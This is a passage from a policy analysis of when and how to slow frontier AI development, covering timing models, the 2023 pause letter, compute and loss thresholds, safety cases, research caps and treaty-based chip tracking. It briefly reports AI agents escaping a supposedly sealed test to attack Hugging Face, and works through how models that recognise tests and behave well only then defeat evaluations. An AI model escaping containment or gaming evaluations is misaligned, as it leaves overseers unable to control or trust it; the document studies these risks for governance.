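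Bostrom's first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, the launch increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

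The more realistic choice is when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay, and that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* under these assumptions.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
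|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense here only when the risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Fast research finishes soon, so a long delay is unnecessary, and if research is very slow, too many people die while waiting for it.

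The table does not show how much risk remains at the end of the wait. By Bostrom's formula, if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should stop waiting once the chance that everyone dies has fallen to about 19 per cent. This follows from the assumptions, since success gives each survivor more than a thousand extra years of life, but so high a risk is a good reason to examine those assumptions carefully.

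Some of the results are also quite sensitive to the model's assumptions. When the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. The best delay changes much less in the cases with faster research.

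In a later version of the model, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases, one before a system is ready and one between its completion and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

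Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong objected that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately.

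Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a more detailed reply. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but he writes here only for himself. He calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at stake. He also doubts Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent.

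The gap arises because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant one-in-40 risk of death each year, but people's risk is low for decades and then climbs. Carlsmith's figure is therefore more accurate for a delay of a few years, the kind most people are arguing about. With an annual death rate of 0.75 per cent in Bostrom's formula, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged during the wait. Still, the correction makes waiting look considerably better even if one cares only about people alive today.

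If we also count future people, the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1 per cent a year, leaving AI aside. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and he thinks this should be easy for the first few years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 analysis by Binder that also takes the viewpoint of humanity as a whole, found that it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, which is much less than 19 per cent.

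Bostrom's advice to pause after completion also depends on the finished system being safe to keep and study. His basic model puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test that OpenAI believed it had sealed off. If a superintelligence could escape or be stolen before anyone decided to launch it, the best time to pause would be earlier than Bostrom suggests. People would then have to give up some of what they could learn from the finished system.

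### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known attempt to slow AI early was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Acemoglu, whose paper with Lensman came out four months later. No laboratory visibly paused, according to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*.

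Koh and Sanguanmoo now consider the letter premature. They say that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them taught people a lot about the technology's benefits and dangers. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, but those incidents did little lasting damage either. A good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small. In the worked example, however, even if researchers would discover half of all dangers, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 per cent. It is hard to argue that the first models after GPT-4 were that likely to cause a permanent disaster.

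Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not carry out long tasks coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so he argues that studying their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. In terms of the worked example, he thinks researchers would have found almost nothing during the wait, in which case building at once is the better choice.

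Amodei has since come to support slowing down, because current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His company would have had to stop in 2023, so he had an interest in finding the letter unconvincing. But it would have to slow down now as well, and people other than AI executives also think safety research works best late. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this view among common objections to slowing AI, and Bostrom's later model relies on it.

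Amodei's objection is fairly strong against a pause for alignment research, but weaker against a pause for building institutions. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to start counting chips, hiring inspectors or drafting emergency powers, none of which required a model that could deceive anyone. But they could have done all this without a pause and mostly didn't, and the pause the letter proposed wouldn't have given them much reason to use the extra time.

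Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", which means acquiring the ability to stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that they must, but they need not stop now. He thinks opponents of restraint who admit that the danger is realistic should acknowledge that everyone would die under their plan in any future where humanity could survive only by slowing down.

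The worked example supports Carlsmith. Waiting was worth 66.5 because the government would cancel the project if researchers found a danger. If nobody had the power to cancel it, the discovery would change nothing and waiting would be worth 42.75, less than building at once. Bostrom similarly argues that the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. So the means of stopping a project have to exist before the warning arrives, and they take years to set up. That is a reason to start setting them up early, even for someone who agrees with Amodei that an early pause would have been useless.

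Rather than one long pause after which everybody races again, Carlsmith would prefer a permanent system in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and can realistically do so. He suggests that within a country, an independent regulator that builds no AI itself could approve each stage, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. He criticizes campaigners who demand something like a formal proof of safety or a sweeping consensus before development resumes, because other dangers continue in the meantime. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, with its conditions of scientific consensus and strong public support, seems open to this criticism.

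He is less confident about restraint between rival states. International inspectors might have to see a country's most valuable algorithms to approve its next model, and might pass them on. A system strong enough to stop everyone could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Better algorithms are a problem for him, as they are for Barnett. If they halve the computation needed for the same performance about every eight months, an estimate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He concludes that states could probably hold back dangerous systems for a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research anyway.

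Bostrom lists a loss of public trust among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If nobody heeds a premature call and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning may lose credibility. The 2023 letter doesn't seem to have had that effect, since the 2025 statement still found wide support and by September 2026 Amodei was asking for slower progress. But the laboratories ignored the letter, so we can't learn much from it about how the public would react to a real pause that proved unnecessary.

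### Stored-up progress

A pause may also make later progress more sudden. If a government forbids large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, companies can use all the improvements at once when the ban ends. People in the field call this stored-up progress an "overhang". Suppose that during a two-year pause companies double their stock of chips each year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. By the end, companies would have four times as many chips and need only a ninth of the computation for the same result. The first training run after the pause could therefore be equivalent to one 36 times as large as the last run before it. Without the pause, companies would probably have made that increase in several steps and learned something from each.

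Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to the models in between. In the worst case, a ban might last until people could build a dangerous system on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then nobody could control it.

But a government can end a pause gradually. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator raises the limit in steps, so companies cannot use all the stored-up progress on the first day. A government can also limit what builds up by restricting chips and research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during such a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. The safety research from those two years would still be available afterwards.

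This reply works only if someone is still in charge when the pause ends. The 2023 letter asked for a short halt to large training runs. A halt like that with a fixed end date and no rules afterwards would have been badly exposed to the problem. A permanent approval system is much less exposed but much harder to set up.

### Rules based on a wrong picture

Early rules may also lock in a focus on the wrong problem. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is 80 to 90 per cent likely within 20 years, but he argues that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules become hard to change because they shape what people build and which interests grow up around it.

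Ball's main example is open models, whose weights anyone can download. Rules written out of fear of rogue AI might make these models too difficult to publish. If the main danger turned out to be a few companies with enormous power, the rules would have destroyed one of the best protections against it. Ball admits that open models could also turn out to be terrible. He thinks nobody knows enough yet about the technology or its economics to decide, and that governments should therefore take small steps now and leave ambitious ones for later.

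Ball is right that governments have trouble revising laws, and the history of compute thresholds will show how quickly a technical definition can become outdated. But if governments wait, the industry's own choices may become just as hard to change, as happened with the car. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also start from the difficulty of regulating a technology that moves faster than the law, and conclude that governments should make radical efforts to keep as many options open as possible. A government might do this by learning what companies are building and hiring people who understand it, without deciding in advance what the main danger is.

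Ball's record suggests that he and Carlsmith disagree less than it seems. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him. This is roughly how an adaptive speed limit is supposed to work, with the rule changing as evidence arrives. But Ball would wait for the evidence before building most of the regulatory machinery that Carlsmith would build in advance.

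### Precaution on both sides

Many supporters of early action appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that the strong form of the principle forbids everything, including precaution. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

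Bostrom's paper applies much the same objection to superintelligence. If nobody builds it, everyone alive today will still die, most of them of diseases it might have cured. Anyone who wants to stop AI as a precaution has to explain why those deaths matter less than the ones AI might cause.

One explanation is that the two losses differ in kind. People who die during a delay are lost for ever, but the survivors can still build the technology later, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. Sunstein himself came to defend narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, using the economists' idea of option value. Under these principles, a society does not forbid every risk but decides how much to give up to keep a choice open. Someone with the numbers could use the worked example to calculate that amount.

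A ban may itself be hard to reverse, even though a parliament can legally repeal it quickly. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because at every review the people in charge might be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer a little more delay. If so, the ban also sacrifices quasi-option value, and treating delay as reversible and launch as irreversible makes delay look better than it is.

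Carlsmith suggests clauses that end the controls automatically unless the government renews them. The government would then have to justify the controls with fresh evidence every few years. But AI companies would know when to lobby against renewal, and the controls might end just when a dangerous system was nearly ready.

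## Deciding which future systems a rule should stop

A law against building dangerous AI has to define "dangerous" in terms a regulator can check before the system exists. Nobody can measure danger directly in advance, so proposals rely on a proxy, something people can measure early that tends to rise with danger. A rule based on a proxy can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by stopping a harmless one. The measures available earliest are the poorest guides to what a model will be able to do.

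### Training computation

A developer chooses the size of a training run before starting it, and an outsider can estimate that size from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same thing as weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The usual estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To predict one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per parameter. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and then only that part counts.)

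Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than six times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and about a sixteenth of the threshold in American measures. The last column of the table shows how much text a 70-billion-parameter model could train on before reaching each threshold.

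| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | What it triggers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 24 billion |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Prohibition | 2.4 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra legal duties | 24 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's executive order of 2023 (in force until January 2025); California's SB 53 | Reporting and safety duties | 240 trillion |

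Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban a hundred times below the American reporting threshold, even though a mistaken ban does a developer much more harm than a mistaken reporting duty. They think one missed superintelligence would be far worse than many cancelled harmless models. Such a low threshold would catch many harmless models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and hardly anyone considers it a threat to humanity. Under the treaty, people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model at that scale.

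Relying on computation also leads to errors in the other direction, because two training runs of the same size can produce very different models. The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that score well. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the warning. The best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and the change roughly coincides with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning.

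Lawmakers can fix part of this problem by counting the computation used in later rounds of training as well as the first, as SB 53 does. But no threshold on training covers the computation a finished model uses while it works on a problem.

### Better algorithms

A threshold that is right today becomes too loose as researchers learn to do more with the same computation. At the rates that Barnett cites, between 3 and 60 times less computation each year for the same ability, the effect compounds quickly. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what would take the following amount today:

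| Yearly improvement | Improvement over three years | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would by then produce a model that would take almost three times the computing power of the EU threshold to train today. At 10 times a year, it would produce one that would take ten times the American threshold.

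To keep blocking models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improved. After three years the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² at the slow rate, or to 10²¹ at 10 times a year. At the faster rate, within two years a run too small to need approval under the treaty could match one that it would forbid today. The draft treaty lets its members change the thresholds, but Barnett thinks that unchecked progress would probably make any rule based on computation unworkable eventually.

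If lawmakers want extra duties to fall only on the few most advanced developers, they would have to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. A fixed threshold would become too strict, because ordinary companies would start to cross it as chips get cheaper. Lawmakers who fear a particular level of ability would have to lower the threshold instead. A legislature that hasn't chosen between these aims will find it hard to revise the threshold sensibly.

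### Loss as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, a measure that depends less on how much computation the developer used. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

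OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Between those two points, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to about 47 per cent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be around 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

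He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would promise not to pass the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects the monitors that read models' written reasoning to work less and less well, and his example of a milestone is a successor to them.

A loss limit would erode less than a compute threshold as algorithms improve. A developer whose better algorithm reaches the limit with a tenth of the computation would still have to stop there. Developers can also measure loss during training and forecast it fairly well beforehand, so a regulator would not have to wait for the finished model.

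But there may not be much time to agree on a number. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trend lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI's test text is small, as the company admits.

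Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

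| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

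The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he points out that developers can adjust training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, a company whose limit depended on a test of code might keep some of its code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards.

The remaining drawback is that companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also been working on tasks that were accidentally impossible.

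The capability scores come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but independent evidence supports them. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses in OpenAI's data, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress between them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open models that reason before answering. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of open models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a loss limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once a limit leaves companies able to improve their models only in ways that don't lower loss.

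Companies also can't yet compare their losses. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they will report losses per token of 1.00 and 0.77. The difference comes only from how they split the text, yet it is as large as all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-3.5 and the models that solve open mathematical problems.

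Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company also tests its models on its own private code. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, for now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. An outside body could measure every company's models on the same test text, which it would have to keep secret because a public text would soon end up in somebody's training data.

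Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one, and both want several measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements are closer to what people fear, but nobody can make the first two until the model exists.

### Tests and safety cases

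A capability test can show directly whether a model can break into a network or design an experiment, but someone has to train the model first. Testing intermediate versions during training gives developers some warning, though a version that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning may be much weaker than the final one. By the time a finished model fails a test, its weights already exist and someone could steal them.

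A good test result is much less valuable if models can suspect they are being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of models have dangerous aims, and a test exposes 80 per cent of those while passing every safe model. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do. The test then exposes only 8 per cent of them, and a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to just over 9, so a regulator learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still show that a model is dangerous, so testing remains worthwhile, but mainly as a way to find problems and much less as a reason to let a company continue.

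Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested as their loss falls towards 0.70. If he is right, tests will become less reliable at about the loss where he thinks new capabilities will appear.

Some proposals use test results as part of a safety case, which is a company's evidence-based argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Outside auditors judge the argument, and the company has to stop if they find it unconvincing. An advantage of this approach is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. Carlsmith's permanent system, in which developers meet a safety standard before each new stage, would work similarly.

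The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and campaigns for slowing it, thinks this is the wrong rule for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A company can also create danger without deploying anything, because thieves could steal its algorithms and use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere.

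Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies proceed. They might treat companies unequally, or make dangerous models look respectable by approving them. Westover also thinks the rule would discourage companies from running models on tasks where the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about them.

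Requiring the safety case before training would address the complaint about timing. Amodei, for example, wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start to train a new frontier model. But an assessment at that point is a forecast about a model nobody has tested, which makes the problem of judgement worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports these assessments and thinks governments should have the power to block a model. He expects the decisions to be contentious but prefers them to trusting the companies. The group mainly objects to making everything depend on such decisions.

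### Capping research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computation a company uses to make AI more capable. A regulator would then not have to decide which future models are dangerous, because the limit would slow progress towards all of them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a cap on computing power for capabilities research would work. A company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours, and whether the results feed into training. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. Human reviewers and AI models then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an independent auditor checks the totals before the company publishes them. In the paper's example disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers. A cap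 would force it to move much of that 64 per cent to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

This approach also has gaps. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes evasion harder but would restrict some useful safety research. More efficient experiments would gradually weaken a cap, just as better algorithms weaken a threshold. Growth in computing power would also weaken a cap set as a percentage of a company's chips. If the company doubles its stock every year, then after a little over two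 years 15 per cent will provide as much computation as 64 per cent did at the start. To avoid this, Westover suggests fixing the cap at a percentage of the company's computing budget at the end of 2026.

The argument for restricting research as well as large training runs is fairly strong, because most of the work that leads to a better model happens outside the final run. In Lifland's modelling, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These estimates come from a group with a clear policy preference and have wide error margins, but the difference between days and months is large enough to matter.

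Capabilities research may not be the best place to find computing power for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

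In Larsen and Dean's example, by contrast, most of the computation freed by the cap goes to customers, and much less goes to safety research. Gan's result depends on extra computation producing safety knowledge at a useful rate. If researchers mainly need time to think, or to observe how AI systems behave, a cap that delays capabilities would help safety more than the model suggests.

### A combined trigger

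Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests comparing proposals for pacing by what sets them off, which safeguards they require, which inputs they restrict, and what someone has to verify. A rule that combined the measures above might look like this:

| When | What someone measures | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Computation spent on capabilities research | The company moves chips to other work |
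| Before training | Planned FLOP, including reinforcement learning | The company needs approval |
| During training | Loss on a secret text that an outside body holds | Training stops until monitoring has reached an agreed milestone |
| After training, before internal use | Capability, evasion of monitoring, and speed-up of AI research | The company may not use the model for research until a longer waiting period has passed |

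The rule would have to apply when a model crossed any one of the limits. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the loss limit and o3 only the capability limit, so a rule that required both would have covered neither model. Applying the rule when any one limit is crossed also produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, the rule will flag about 27 per cent of harmless models.

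The combination would also catch fewer dangerous models than simple multiplication suggests, because the three measures tend to fail on the same models. If their failures were unrelated and each missed 40 per cent of dangerous models, together they would miss only about 6 per cent. But a company that put most of its effort into clever reinforcement learning could stay within the limits on both total computation and loss, leaving the regulator to depend on the tests after training. Those tests come too late for anyone who thinks the model should never have existed, which is the best reason to keep the cap on research as well.

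A regulator would also need to be able to change the numbers without a new law each time. It could lower the computation limit by a factor of three every year unless evidence showed that algorithms were improving more slowly, and it could exempt large models for narrow uses such as weather forecasting. Companies would know years ahead what to expect, and the rule would no longer weaken when the legislature was slow to act.

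A company could get around any of these limits by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland considers this the obvious way to evade almost any restriction on AI research, including a waiting period that sets no limit on computation. A regulator therefore needs a reliable account of a company's chips before it can enforce any limit, however well chosen.

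## Tracking chips and verifying that nobody is building

Before a model exists, inspectors can look for the chips needed to train it. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are harder to track because they are information, which a researcher can carry out of the building on a memory stick.

### The chip supply chain

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. Nvidia designs the vast majority, as Scher and colleagues point out in the notes to their draft treaty. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines those plants need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need a special fast memory, and two or three companies dominate that market.

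China is developing its own chip supply chain around Huawei, but it is still small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips together have roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs transmission lines and a substation, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents, without needing anyone's permission, to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has a capacity of up to 286 megawatts and about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, much like a home charger for an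 electric car, so satellites will not find them.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, today's chips will make up only about 30 per cent of the total in a year and 9 per cent in two. Scher and colleagues still think governments should track old chips as well as new ones, because a secret project needs a certain number of untracked chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.

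### The draft treaty step by step

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. An unmonitored cluster could have at most 16 H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two, and a single rack of Nvidia's newer chips would exceed the limit.

Governments would begin by finding the chips that already exist. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records. Officials would also pose as buyers on the black market and interview the technicians who build data centres. Rival governments would check the results with satellites, electricity data and visits. Because aluminium smelters use about as much power as a large data centre, inspectors might even tour them to make sure nobody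 has secretly converted one.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the treaty's standard for measuring chip performance, but about half that, 5 × 10¹⁴, is realistic in training. The table uses the training rate to show how long clusters of different sizes would need for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP, next to the treaty's schedule for finding those clusters.

| Chips in cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
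|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 231 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 |

The authorities should reach all but the very largest clusters before anyone could finish a prohibited run, and the largest are the easiest to see. But Scher and colleagues doubt that the search would go smoothly. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. The draft also gives inconsistent deadlines. Its main text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic.

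Monitors would track every new chip from the factory to its installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Members could buy chips from each other fairly freely, but the treaty would normally forbid sales to non-members. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules than chips, because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones long after its government has left the treaty.

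Owners would keep their chips, but the chips would have to be in monitored sites. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras added. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared building and use it over the internet, as many companies already do with rented chips.

Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference, since people could keep using existing models. One way is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, and each exchange could be about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. That would take about three hours over a line that carries 100 megabits a second. The same line could carry around two million words of text a second, which is plenty for answering customers. If inspectors couldn't reliably tell what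 a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal, but the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit and published the weights of many of them. Nobody could recall the published ones, but the treaty could make it illegal to improve them much.

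The restrictions on research would cover better general training methods, faster AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues think the number of people involved is manageable, with about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and perhaps a few hundred who are critical to frontier models.

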